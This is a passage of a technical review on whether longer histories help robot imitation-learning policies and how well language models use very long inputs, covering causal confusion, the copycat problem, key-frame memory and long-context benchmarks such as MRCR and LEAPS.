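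Two companies published broader results in August 2026. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* presents a robot model with a 30-second context window. The window holds a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot's live observations fill the rest. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. The company had not trained the model to learn from demonstrations in its context window, and suspects that the ability comes from the repetition in ordinary physical work. When given two demonstrations, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and worked out the movements in between.

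This result is striking for in-context learning, but it is weak evidence for long windows because half a minute of context was enough. Retraining for ten steps on five minutes of data per task worked better, raising the success rate to 83%, and the company describes the skills learned from context as more brittle.

According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, the company's model, S1, can carry out a task lasting up to ten minutes after watching one video of it. Potting a plant was one of four long tasks absent from the model's training data, and the robot began it 11 minutes after the team started recording the demonstration.

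To test the effect of the video, the company trained two versions of a policy on the same data, one prompted by video and the other by language. After 100,000 hours of training data, the video version succeeded at 66% of steps on unfamiliar tasks and the language version at 9%. With only 1,000 hours of data, the language version did better on familiar tasks, 53% to 43%. The company estimates that one demonstration in context worked about as well as retraining on 380, although retraining on 2,000 did better than either, at 86%.

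The 66% is the success rate per step, and a person stepped in after each failure so that the later steps could still be counted. If failures were independent, a robot with that rate would complete ten steps in a row less than 2% of the time, and these tasks have dozens of steps. S1 often retries after a mistake, so the real figure may be higher, but the experiment did not measure how often S1 finished a task without help.

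Skild AI objects that RoboTTT and GEN-1.5 mostly handled tasks that were short or familiar from training. The objection is fair to both, but ten minutes is also short for a robot that works all day. None of these experiments required a robot to use something it had seen hours or days earlier.

The gains from longer histories do not automatically carry over to a general-purpose language model with a demonstration in its context window. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites work in which a single demonstration brought no overall improvement when a language model chose the robot's actions directly. It notes that a robot agent makes tens to hundreds of decisions in one run, while most methods present the demonstration only once, at the beginning. The paper argues that the model needs the right part of the demonstration at the right moment, which requires selecting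 from the context rather than enlarging it.

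## Why can more history make a robot perform worse?

GR00T finished fewer toy cars when Jiang and colleagues gave it one past camera frame. The difference was only three runs and could be luck, but researchers who train robots and self-driving cars have reported similar drops in performance for years. These drops are puzzling because a policy that ignored the extra frame would do no worse than before.

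More history can hurt performance because of how these policies learn. In imitation learning, training adjusts a policy until its outputs match the actions of a demonstrator, usually a person operating the machine. The policy can lower its training error by using any input that predicts the demonstrator's action, even one that played no part in the demonstrator's decision. The resulting failure is called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule matches the recordings very well but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the policy itself brakes. If the dashboard is hidden, the same network has to learn to look for reasons to brake,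 such as a pedestrian.

A history works much like that light, because it shows what the demonstrator was doing a moment ago.

### A car that stays put at a green light

Suppose a recording covers 30 seconds of waiting at a red light and 30 seconds of driving after it turns green. A driving policy must choose between braking and accelerating ten times a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets 599 of the 600 decisions right. A policy that bases its actions on the light's color but misclassifies it one time in a hundred gets about 594 right, so training favors the policy that repeats the previous action.

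The only decision the policy got wrong in the recording was the decision to drive off. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own. It has been braking, so it keeps braking even after the light turns green.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, which is also the source of the traffic light example. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the history reveals what those actions were, both of which are normal in robotics. To look for copying, they gave policies for six simulated robots two consecutive observations, then trained a separate network to guess each action from the nine actions before it. For all six robots, the guesses were more accurate on the policy's runs than on the demonstrator's. The error was 8 times smaller for a hopping robot and nearly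 40 times smaller for a humanoid. Policies with more predictable actions tended to perform worse. A walking robot fell because its knee stayed extended, and some policies for a running robot never started to move.

A driving policy can have a version of this problem even without seeing past images. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained policies for simulated city traffic on a single image and the car's current speed. In the training recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The researchers called this the inertia problem.

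### Better on recordings, worse on the road

Researchers usually check a trained network by testing it on recordings held out from training. A driving experiment by Wang and co-workers, reprinted in de Haan's paper, shows why this check fails here. They trained two identical networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and gave one the car's recent path as well as the current view.

| | With history | Without history |
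|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove worse on all three driving measures, though the collision counts varied a lot. In their own tests, de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen in Atari games. As in the driving test, the Pong policy that could see the number had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored lower in play than the policy that couldn't.

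Held-out recordings, like the training data, contain the demonstrator's history, so copying from it works well there. Copying fails only when the history consists of the policy's own actions. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples, would have made the held-out predictions worse.

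One remedy is to keep the policy from encoding its previous action. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover that action from the policy's internal features, and penalized the policy whenever the second network succeeded. Because the previous action is often the correct next one, they also gave the second network the next action, so that the penalty applied only to information that didn't help predict the next action. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained their network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the measured speed.

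Hiding an input that a policy copies may just lead it to copy another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead.

### Too many possible pasts

The most thorough recent study of the problem is *BPP* (Big Picture Policies), by Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026). They argue that copying past actions is only one of the shortcuts a history makes possible. They think the underlying problem is that demonstrations can cover only a tiny share of possible histories, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length.

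If a robot spooning sugar into coffee can succeed, miss or spill on each attempt, ten attempts can go 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. A skilled demonstrator nearly always succeeds, so even several hundred demonstrations cover very few of these sequences. The robot misses more often than the demonstrator did, so after a few attempts its history may be unlike anything in training. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) made a similar point about cars. The more variables a model observes, such as the car's speed or earlier commands, the more thinly the data covers their combinations.

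Mark and colleagues tested this account on a simulated robot that had to enter the code 1112134 on nine buttons. The buttons changed places between runs. The last digit entered isn't enough to choose the next one, since a 1 can precede a 1, a 2 or a 3. The policy received the current observation and four earlier ones from the last four seconds. The team trained a classifier to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed from the policy's internal features. If the classifier succeeds, the policy has kept track of its progress.

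The first test compared policies trained to predict action chunks of 10 or 50 actions. Both tracked the count well on the demonstrator's runs. On the robot's own runs, tracking got 7.2 times worse with the short chunks, close to random guessing, and 2.9 times worse with the long ones. (In the paper, this change appears as a fall in accuracy in one place and a rise in error in another, but a rise in error fits the other figures better.) The robot was also much more successful at entering the code after training with long chunks, even when it carried out only the first 10 actions of each.

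The traffic light example shows why longer chunks might help. A policy that predicts one action at a time and always copies its previous action is wrong in one of the 600 decisions. If it has to predict 50 actions at a time, copying makes 50 of its predictions partly wrong, because they extend past the moment the driver accelerates. Training then rewards looking at the light more strongly.

In the second test, the researchers trained the policy's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into features, to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which is exactly the information the policy needs from the past. This training improved accuracy on new runs by the demonstrator. On the robot's own runs, however, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of buttons pressed in the correct order fell from about 56% to 19%. The encoder had evidently learned to infer the count in ways that worked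 only for histories like the demonstrator's.

That result is good evidence that a better training objective won't fix the problem. But it comes from one simulated task and doesn't show directly that missing histories are the cause. Adding demonstrations is a more direct test, and the team tried it with a real robot that swaps mugs in a coffee machine. At first, more data made the policy with plain history worse, perhaps because it added more varied behavior. With enough of the 900 demonstrations, that policy caught up with the team's method.

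### A few key frames

Their method, BPP, makes the histories more alike instead of collecting more of them. The policy receives the current observation and a few key frames, which are past images from the moments that matter for the task. In the sugar example, a key frame would show sugar landing in the coffee. The policy then receives nearly the same input whether the robot succeeds at once or misses five times first, and the demonstrations cover that input.

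Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model, picks the key frames. Once a second, the system sends it the latest wrist-camera images and those from the previous query, with a yes-or-no question written for the task, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. If Gemini answers yes several times in a row, the system keeps only the first frame. Gemini takes three to five seconds to answer. To prepare the policy for this delay, the researchers withheld key frames less than three seconds old during training.

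Experiments on a real two-armed robot compared BPP with three other policies. In the drawer task, the robot searches six drawers for a key. In the marshmallow task, it moves exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then presses a button. In the stacking task, it takes apart a pile of three colored pieces and rebuilds it in the original order.

| | Current observation only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
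|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Mug replacement | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking (partial credit) | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

Plain history lowered the success rate on two of the four tasks, and it changed the kind of mistake the robot made. Without history, the robot opened the same drawer again and again or pressed the button after one handful. With history, it often failed to grasp things, stalled after opening a drawer or went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. "Plain history" here meant only four or five past observations, spread over 12 to 40 seconds, so even a very short history can do this damage. (The 40% for the policy without history on the marshmallow task is well above the 15% limit calculated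 earlier for two identical scoops. The scene probably gave it a clue, since every test began with three marshmallows in the bowl.)

BPP had the best result on every task, but it still failed nearly half the time and completed the whole stacking puzzle in only 2 of 18 runs. Most of its failures involved situations missing from the demonstrations, such as dropping the key inside a drawer. Gemini also sometimes counted a handful when the robot had dropped nothing, so the robot pressed the button too early. On the mug task, error-free key frames raised success only from 60% to 70%, so the choice of frames wasn't the main weakness. The larger limitation is that, as with other compact memories, someone has to decide beforehand which events matter and write the question.

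### Predicting past actions

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that newer policies can fail in the opposite way, by hardly using the past actions in their history. They repeated the copycat test on two kinds of policy, both with long histories. Older policies, which output a single best guess, were again more predictable from their past actions than the demonstrator was. Diffusion policies, which are now common and turn random noise into a motion step by step, were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the demonstrator.

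One remedy, past-token prediction, requires the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so that it has to retain them. This is nearly the opposite of Wen and colleagues' method, which removes information about past actions, but each method worked on the policies it was tested with. While running, the policy can also generate several candidate motions, each with a reconstruction of its past actions, and use the one whose reconstruction best matches what the robot actually did. Choosing among five candidates raised success by about 5% on three difficult simulated tasks.

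On four real tasks that require memory, including a two-scoop task, policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average. Policies without history averaged 15%, and policies with plain history scored close to zero on three of the four tasks. The failures resembled those in the BPP experiments. Robots without history miscounted or replaced the wrong object, while robots with plain history fumbled their grasps.

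Mark and colleagues gained less from the method, as the table above shows, and their explanation is convincing. Past-token prediction helps when past actions reveal how far the task has progressed. In the stacking puzzle, the robot's movements show which pieces it has placed. In the drawer search, the robot pulls back in the same way after finding an empty drawer and after failing to grasp the key, so a policy can reconstruct that motion perfectly without learning whether to try the drawer again.

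### Does enough data solve the problem?

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, dispute how serious the problem is. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies on histories of up to 92 timesteps, varying the task, the network design and the number of demonstrations. Plain history failed badly with the network design that Torne and Tang's team had used, but worked on many tasks with a better one. On a task of fitting a square part onto a peg, longer histories lowered success with 50 demonstrations but made no significant difference with 200. Plain history also worked well on their version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations, although their robot and setup differed from those in the BPP study.

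The most informative experiment distinguishes failures of memory from failures of movement. A simulated robot had to push a block to the center and later push it back to the side it came from. With only 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories did worse than policies with short ones, even though the task requires memory. But when a long-history policy did push the block back to one side, it was usually the correct side. The policy had remembered where the block came from but had not learned to push reliably. With 48 demonstrations, success rose with the length of the history, as expected. Grasping tolerates small errors better than pushing, and when the robot could grasp the block, 12 demonstrations were enough for reasonable results.

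On balance, these experiments support the coverage argument. With few demonstrations, longer histories still improved predictions on held-out recordings but made the policies succeed less often in use, as in the 2019 driving table. Training on a mixture of short and long histories removed most of this drop in success and raised success by 1.25 to 2 times when data was scarce. Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy only once and reported the best version saved during training, so small differences between their policies mean little.

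The strongest claim for the importance of training data comes from Physical Intelligence's memory system. In *MEM*, Torne and colleagues report that their VLA performed as well with memory as without it on difficult manipulation tasks that don't require memory, such as folding laundry. They credit the variety of the training data, which included internet video and demonstrations of differing quality and speed. The data also included the robots' own runs and human corrections, which provide histories that expert demonstrations lack. RoboTTT, whose scores rose steadily with longer histories, also had broad pretraining.

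This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by training the same model on narrower data. A version given memory only in the final stage of training used it noticeably less well, which shows that early training with memory matters, but not that variety prevents causal confusion. Even the full training mixture didn't prevent trouble when the system kept its notes uncompressed. Few developers have that much data, and *Workspace Models* (2026) calls plain history infeasible for this reason. That seems too pessimistic for a single simple task, since dozens of demonstrations were enough for Agarwal and colleagues.

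There is at least one related shortcut that no amount of data removes. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, added a small network that corrects a large robot model, whose own weights stay fixed. An operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model proposed:

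correction = operator's action − proposed action

If the small network receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly. It then has to learn the operator's entire action from the images, which was the large model's job. More examples don't help, because canceling is part of the exact solution to the training problem. The researchers withheld the proposed action, and two hours of human corrections raised the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53.3%. This shortcut comes from the model's current proposal rather than its history, but Guo and colleagues group it with shortcuts learned from history and call them all a standing hazard of imitation learning.

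Results from recent driving research are also mixed. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, found that a planner given one frame of its own earlier planning made smaller errors and had fewer collisions than versions given two or four. Old plans are made as if the car will keep moving as it was, so they mislead the planner when the car brakes, stops or restarts. By contrast, the driving model in *LADY* (2025), which was trained on ten past frames, performed worse when given fewer and the same or better when given more. The results may differ because past sensor data remains true after the car brakes, whereas earlier predictions may not.

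### General-purpose models

How much of this applies to a model such as Claude or GPT depends on its training. VLAs learn their motions by imitation, so they are fully exposed to causal confusion, as is any language model that a developer retrains on robot demonstrations.

A general-purpose model used without fine-tuning on a robot's recordings has had no chance to learn that the robot's last command predicts its next one, so the copycat results are weak evidence of how it would behave. However, it learned largely by predicting the next token of text, which is also a kind of imitation, and repeating an earlier pattern is often the right prediction there. A log with the same command forty times in a row might therefore lead the model to repeat it again. Language models do repeat their own errors, but this may not have the same cause or the same fix as the copycat problem. A developer can tell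 a language model to check the traffic light before it repeats a command, while a copycat policy needs new training.

The coverage argument may apply better to language models, since a long log of one robot's failed grasps is probably unlike most of what they have read. Still, the little direct evidence is encouraging. Guo and colleagues could not retrain GPT-6 Astra, so they wrote the operator's corrections into its context. The model reached 99.6% on the tasks they selected from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated manipulation benchmark. However, a person chose those corrections, so the history was closer to a set of key frames than to a complete log.

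## How well do language models use very long inputs?

Even if a general-purpose planner such as Claude or GPT avoids the copycat problem, it still has to find the right entry in a long record and work out how it affects the next command. Nearly all the evidence on how well models do this comes from tests on text. In those tests, the best current models find facts among a million tokens far more reliably than models did at the start of 2026. They are much weaker at working out the current state after a long series of changes, which a controller often needs to do.

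### What the tests ask

In the classic needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher plants one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, a company that works on search tools for AI, points out that the question usually repeats words from the planted sentence, so a model can succeed by matching words.

NoLiMa removes the words that the question and the planted sentence would otherwise share. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted sentence mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma notes that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require such outside knowledge, so a model may answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge rather than because it failed to find the sentence. AbsenceBench tests whether a model notices that a passage is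 missing. One likely difficulty is that the model can't attend to tokens that aren't in the input.

In MRCR v2, a model reads a long conversation filled with near-identical requests and must then return one of the replies, specified by its order. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The hardest version in common use has eight similar requests. A model that found all eight replies but couldn't put them in order would pick the right one an eighth of the time.

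RULER (2024) adds questions that take several steps, such as following a chain of references through the text or combining facts from many places. Roig (2026) recounts in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* that many models with advertised windows of 32,000 tokens or more did not perform satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens.

In all these tests, the answer or its parts are in the text or, for AbsenceBench, missing from it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests two abilities that require the model to compute an answer from the whole input. State tracking means working out the current state from a long series of changes. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many examples and predicting the next case.

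| Test | What the model must do | A similar need in a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | Find one planted fact | Recall the rule the owner stated this morning |
| NoLiMa | Link a question to a fact that shares no words with it | Apply "be careful with fragile things" to a jug in the log |
| AbsenceBench | Notice what is missing | Notice that nobody closed the valve |
| MRCR v2 | Pick one of eight similar items by order | Read the latest of many similar sensor values |
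| RULER | Follow a chain or combine scattered facts | Find the key in the box that is now on the top shelf |
| LEAPS, state tracking | Compute the result of many changes | Know where everything is after an hour of tidying |
| LEAPS, pattern learning | Infer a tendency from many cases | Predict when this gripper will slip |

### How fast recall improved

According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an independent blog post, Gemini 1.5 Pro has accepted a million tokens since February 2024. Two years later, leading models still did badly at the far end of a window that size. The table shows scores on the eight-item version of MRCR v2. The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026), and the other two come from its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

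| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (by April) | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | – | 100% | 96.3% |

In six months, the best OpenAI score for the longest inputs rose from about a third to nearly perfect. The gain came in two jumps, with no improvement at that length from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges, which seems fair for this kind of recall.

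Comparisons between companies are less reliable. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the score OpenAI lists for the newer Opus 4.7. Either the newer model got worse at this task or the testers used different settings, and the scores don't show which. OpenAI's September table has no long-context scores for any Claude or Gemini model. It also omits GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the rest of the field has caught up.

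OpenAI's September figures are also the best each model achieved at any level of reasoning effort. A robot planner with a few seconds per decision may not have time for that level. Even at 96.3%, a controller that made one such lookup a minute would get about two an hour wrong, if every lost point were a wrong answer. The harness can put the newest sensor reading at the end of the context, where the model doesn't have to search for it. The harder lookups are for older values, such as the last pressure reading before the pump started.

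Scores on problems with several steps have risen too. In GraphWalks, the model receives a network of links between random codes and must find, for example, the codes reachable from a given starting point. The score penalizes both missing and wrong answers. For this search at a million tokens, OpenAI reported 9.4% for GPT-5.4, 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's report, gives higher scores for two later Anthropic models, 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79.4% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 91.1% at 256,000 tokens, so it still does worse on longer inputs, although a longer input here also means a bigger network to search.

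### Keeping track of changes

In LEAPS, published in October 2026, Yen and colleagues tested 30 models. Five run only on their makers' services: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other 25 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama 3.1, ProLong, GPT-OSS, Qwen 3 and 3.5, Gemma 4, Nemotron and Kimi Linear families.

The simplest of the twelve tasks is the game of cups and balls. The text describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by a long list of swaps. The model must say where the three balls on one table ended up. In another task, it tracks piles of coins as someone adds, removes and swaps them. The tasks based on real data include working out what a few lines of a program look like after months of edits. A person with a pen and paper could solve the cup game perfectly, and the answer stays short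 however long the list gets.

Recall was fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. State tracking declined smoothly. Pattern learning sometimes improved at first, as expected with more examples, and then declined. Scores on the new tasks fell by as much as 80% over that range. The largest drops may exaggerate the problem, because at 128,000 tokens some open-weight models had too little room left in their windows for reasoning.

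How much Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, declines on longer inputs depends on the test. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the instruction-tuned version's score fell from 100% to 99.1% on finding planted facts, from 91.1% to 62.8% on a four-item version of MRCR, and from 75.1% to 42.7% on GraphWalks. At 128,000 tokens, its average score on state tracking was slightly below that of simple guessing.

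The strongest models also declined. Yen and colleagues converted scores to a common scale so they could average tasks with different scoring rules. On this scale, 0 is the mean of all models at all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and 1 is one standard deviation above the mean.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 | Pattern learning, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
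| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Simple guessing | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The five models were almost equally good at state tracking at 8,000 tokens, but their scores differed widely at 128,000, where Gemini 3.5 Flash came last. This is relevant to robotics because Google DeepMind (2026) built its robot-planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on Gemini 3.5 Flash and gave it a window of up to 128,000 tokens. The extra training for robotics may have changed how well the model tracks states, so Flash's score is a reason to test the robot model but doesn't show how well it would do.

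At 512,000 tokens, the five models often did no better than simple guesses on the cups, the coins and a simulated stock market. For the coins, the simple guess is that nothing has changed since the start, so a model that can't beat it isn't keeping track of the coins. Each score is based on only 50 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps in the coin game from 10% to 90%, the scores of the four models they tried fell by up to half at shorter lengths. This hints that the models have trouble following events in order. Coins added and removed can be counted in any order, but swaps have to be followed in sequence, and a model that misses one will be misled by every later swap of those piles. A robot that counts scoops only needs the total, while one that moves things between closed boxes has to keep track of the order of the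 moves.

In the other variation, the researchers listed the stock market's events from last to first, and the tested models' scores barely changed. A person replaying the events would find the reversed list much more awkward, so the result suggests that the models weren't replaying them.

A large caveat is that Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code. A model that can run programs could solve the cup game with a few lines of Python, and many controllers could let it do so. The researchers imposed the rule because many real records are too unstructured for a program to replay. That reason holds for a camera recording, since someone or something has to turn the images into a list of changes before a program can use it. But the rule makes the test harder than the real task when the record is a tidy log of gripper commands.

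It also isn't clear how much of the decline comes from length itself, since a longer list contains more swaps. The distinction hardly matters for a controller, because a longer shift also contains more changes.

Pattern learning gets less attention in robotics, but a model would need it to learn from its log that one wheel pulls to the left or that wet plates slip. Models can fail to use all the data they are given, even though more data should always help with this kind of learning. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B was given a long run of market data but based its answers on a rule drawn from two examples, that the answer was the last number on each line. It did not use the rest of the input, including any data that would have disproved this rule.

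### Invented answers

A controller also has to detect when its log doesn't contain the answer. If the log has no reading for a valve, the controller should check the valve rather than invent a reading, because an invented reading would remove the reason to check.

In March 2026, Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, measured how often models invent answers to questions about long documents. Roig generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so the correct answer to every question is known. Some questions ask about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out, so any specific answer to them is invented. Roig tested 35 open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Granite, Llama, MiniMax and Qwen families with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. The table gives the lowest rate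 of invented answers at any setting for some of these models.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | Not tested |

Roig emphasizes that all 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented more than 10% of these answers, but the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens weren't tested at that length. Comparing each model's results across lengths is more informative. Most got worse with length, some barely changed, and GLM 4.6 went from being one of the better models to inventing most of its answers. A developer couldn't have predicted that change from its results at 128,000 tokens, which is a good reason to test a controller at the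 input length it will use.

When given 32,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but it made up answers to 53% of the trap questions, which asked for information the documents didn't contain. A high recall score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will report when information is missing from its log.

Roig also warns about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Engineers who want predictable behavior often set it to zero. With long inputs, a temperature of zero made models much more likely to repeat themselves endlessly, in the worst case 48 times as often as at a temperature of one. Most text applications can cut off the output and try again, but a moving machine needs a safe default for the seconds when no command arrives.

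These results don't cover Claude, GPT or Gemini, and most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the best current planners probably do better than these rates suggest. The results are more relevant to a company that wants to run a downloadable model on its own robot.

### Why longer inputs are harder

Part of the reason is arithmetic. As described earlier, attention divides a total share of one among all the tokens in the context, according to their scores. Suppose one relevant token scores g points higher than each of the N − 1 others, which all score the same. Its share is then

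share = e^g ÷ (e^g + N − 1)

The relevant token keeps half of the total when e^g equals N − 1, so g must be about the natural logarithm of N, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. If training has produced an advantage of 6.9, enough for half the total among a thousand tokens, the token's share falls to about 0.1% among a million, and the rest goes to tokens that don't matter.

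This makes long inputs harder to use, but not impossible. The advantage the right item needs grows by only 0.7 each time the context doubles, and a model has many attention layers that can narrow the search in stages. GPT-6 Astra's scores show that a model can learn to pick out the right item among a million tokens.

The problem is harder when entries are similar. A log with one temperature reading a second for an hour has 3,600 readings, all equally relevant to a question about temperature. Assuming for simplicity that each reading is one token, relevance alone gives the latest one 1/3,600 of the attention they share. To get half, it needs an attention score about 8.2 higher than the others, and that difference has to come from its time label or position. With eight poems about tapirs, the difference needed is only 1.9. An excellent score on the eight-item test therefore doesn't guarantee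 good performance on a log with thousands of near-identical lines.

The arithmetic only partly explains failures of state tracking. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform before it outputs a token. For a longer chain, it must write down intermediate results, which takes time and tokens. One of the Qwen models in LEAPS tried to list every swap in the cup game and was on item 817 when its allowance ran out. Yen and colleagues gave reasoning models up to 16,000 extra tokens for writing intermediate results, and doubling that allowance did not generally improve performance.

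The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* showed that models struggled with information in the middle of a long input. In a 2025 study of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, Chroma put the same fact at 11 positions and found that position made no notable difference. Chroma tested this on one simple task, but the result is some reassurance for developers who used to repeat important rules at both ends of the context.

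The 18 models Chroma tested became less accurate when it added irrelevant text to the input but kept the question and the planted fact the same. This loss of accuracy from length alone is context rot in the strict sense. It was worse when the question resembled the fact less closely.

Chroma also planted distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. The model had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave a tip from the same classmate that the writer no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A robot's context fills up with such distractors without anyone planting them. If the owner asks for the mugs to go on the top shelf and later changes it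 to the bottom shelf, both instructions stay in the context.

Some kinds of irrelevant material do more harm than others. Chroma describes an earlier test, Latent List, in which a model had to work out the contents of a list after a fixed number of changes. Padding the input with pairs of changes that canceled out hurt models more than padding it with commands that only printed something. This is a problem for models that read raw robot logs, which are full of actions such as picking up a cup and putting it back.

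These models are well over a year old, and the effects have surely changed in size. The results from LEAPS suggest that the general problem remains but now appears on harder tasks.

### What longer training windows cost

Training on longer inputs presumably helped improve recall, but Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that it can weaken other abilities. They trained small language models from scratch on long books, with windows from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. Models of the same size got the same amount of text and the same number of updates. Performance on short tests of language understanding and general knowledge rose until the window reached about 2,000 tokens, then fell. Next-token prediction on ordinary text was best with a window of about 8,000 tokens.

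The researchers' explanation is that a model can reduce its training error either by storing information in its weights or by looking it up in the context. If chapter one of a novel is still in the window, the model can look up who a character is, so training puts less pressure on it to store lasting information in its weights. To test this, they kept the sequences long but removed the useful long-range context, and both the rise and the later fall disappeared.

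Uzunoglu and colleagues then retrained Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion weights, to answer exam questions with eight documents attached. Models trained with more documents on the right subject later did better when given helpful documents, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this context addiction.

For a machine, the corresponding risk is that a planner works well with a full log but poorly after a restart wipes the log or a faulty sensor writes bad data to it. The evidence for this is indirect. The largest model the team trained from scratch had 750 million weights, and a company training a far larger model can add training data instead of holding the total fixed. This evidence is still a reason to test a long-context controller with its log missing and with errors in its log.

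### From text to video

Much of a robot's history is video, and the text results could mislead in either direction.

Some features of video should make recall harder. An instruction and an image have no words in common, so searching old frames resembles NoLiMa more than the easy planted-fact test. Neighboring frames are also nearly identical, which by the arithmetic above makes it hard to single out one of them. The model also has to compare frames to notice a change that a text log would record on its own line. More memory won't help if the model misreads the images.

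Other features should make it easier. A mug that sits on the shelf for a minute appears in dozens of frames, and the model needs to find only one of them. More importantly, a camera shows the current state of most of a room, whereas the cup game shows only the list of swaps. The robot can see that a plate is on the table without replaying an hour of tidying. It needs to track only what it can't see, such as the contents of closed drawers or the number of scoops already in the tray.

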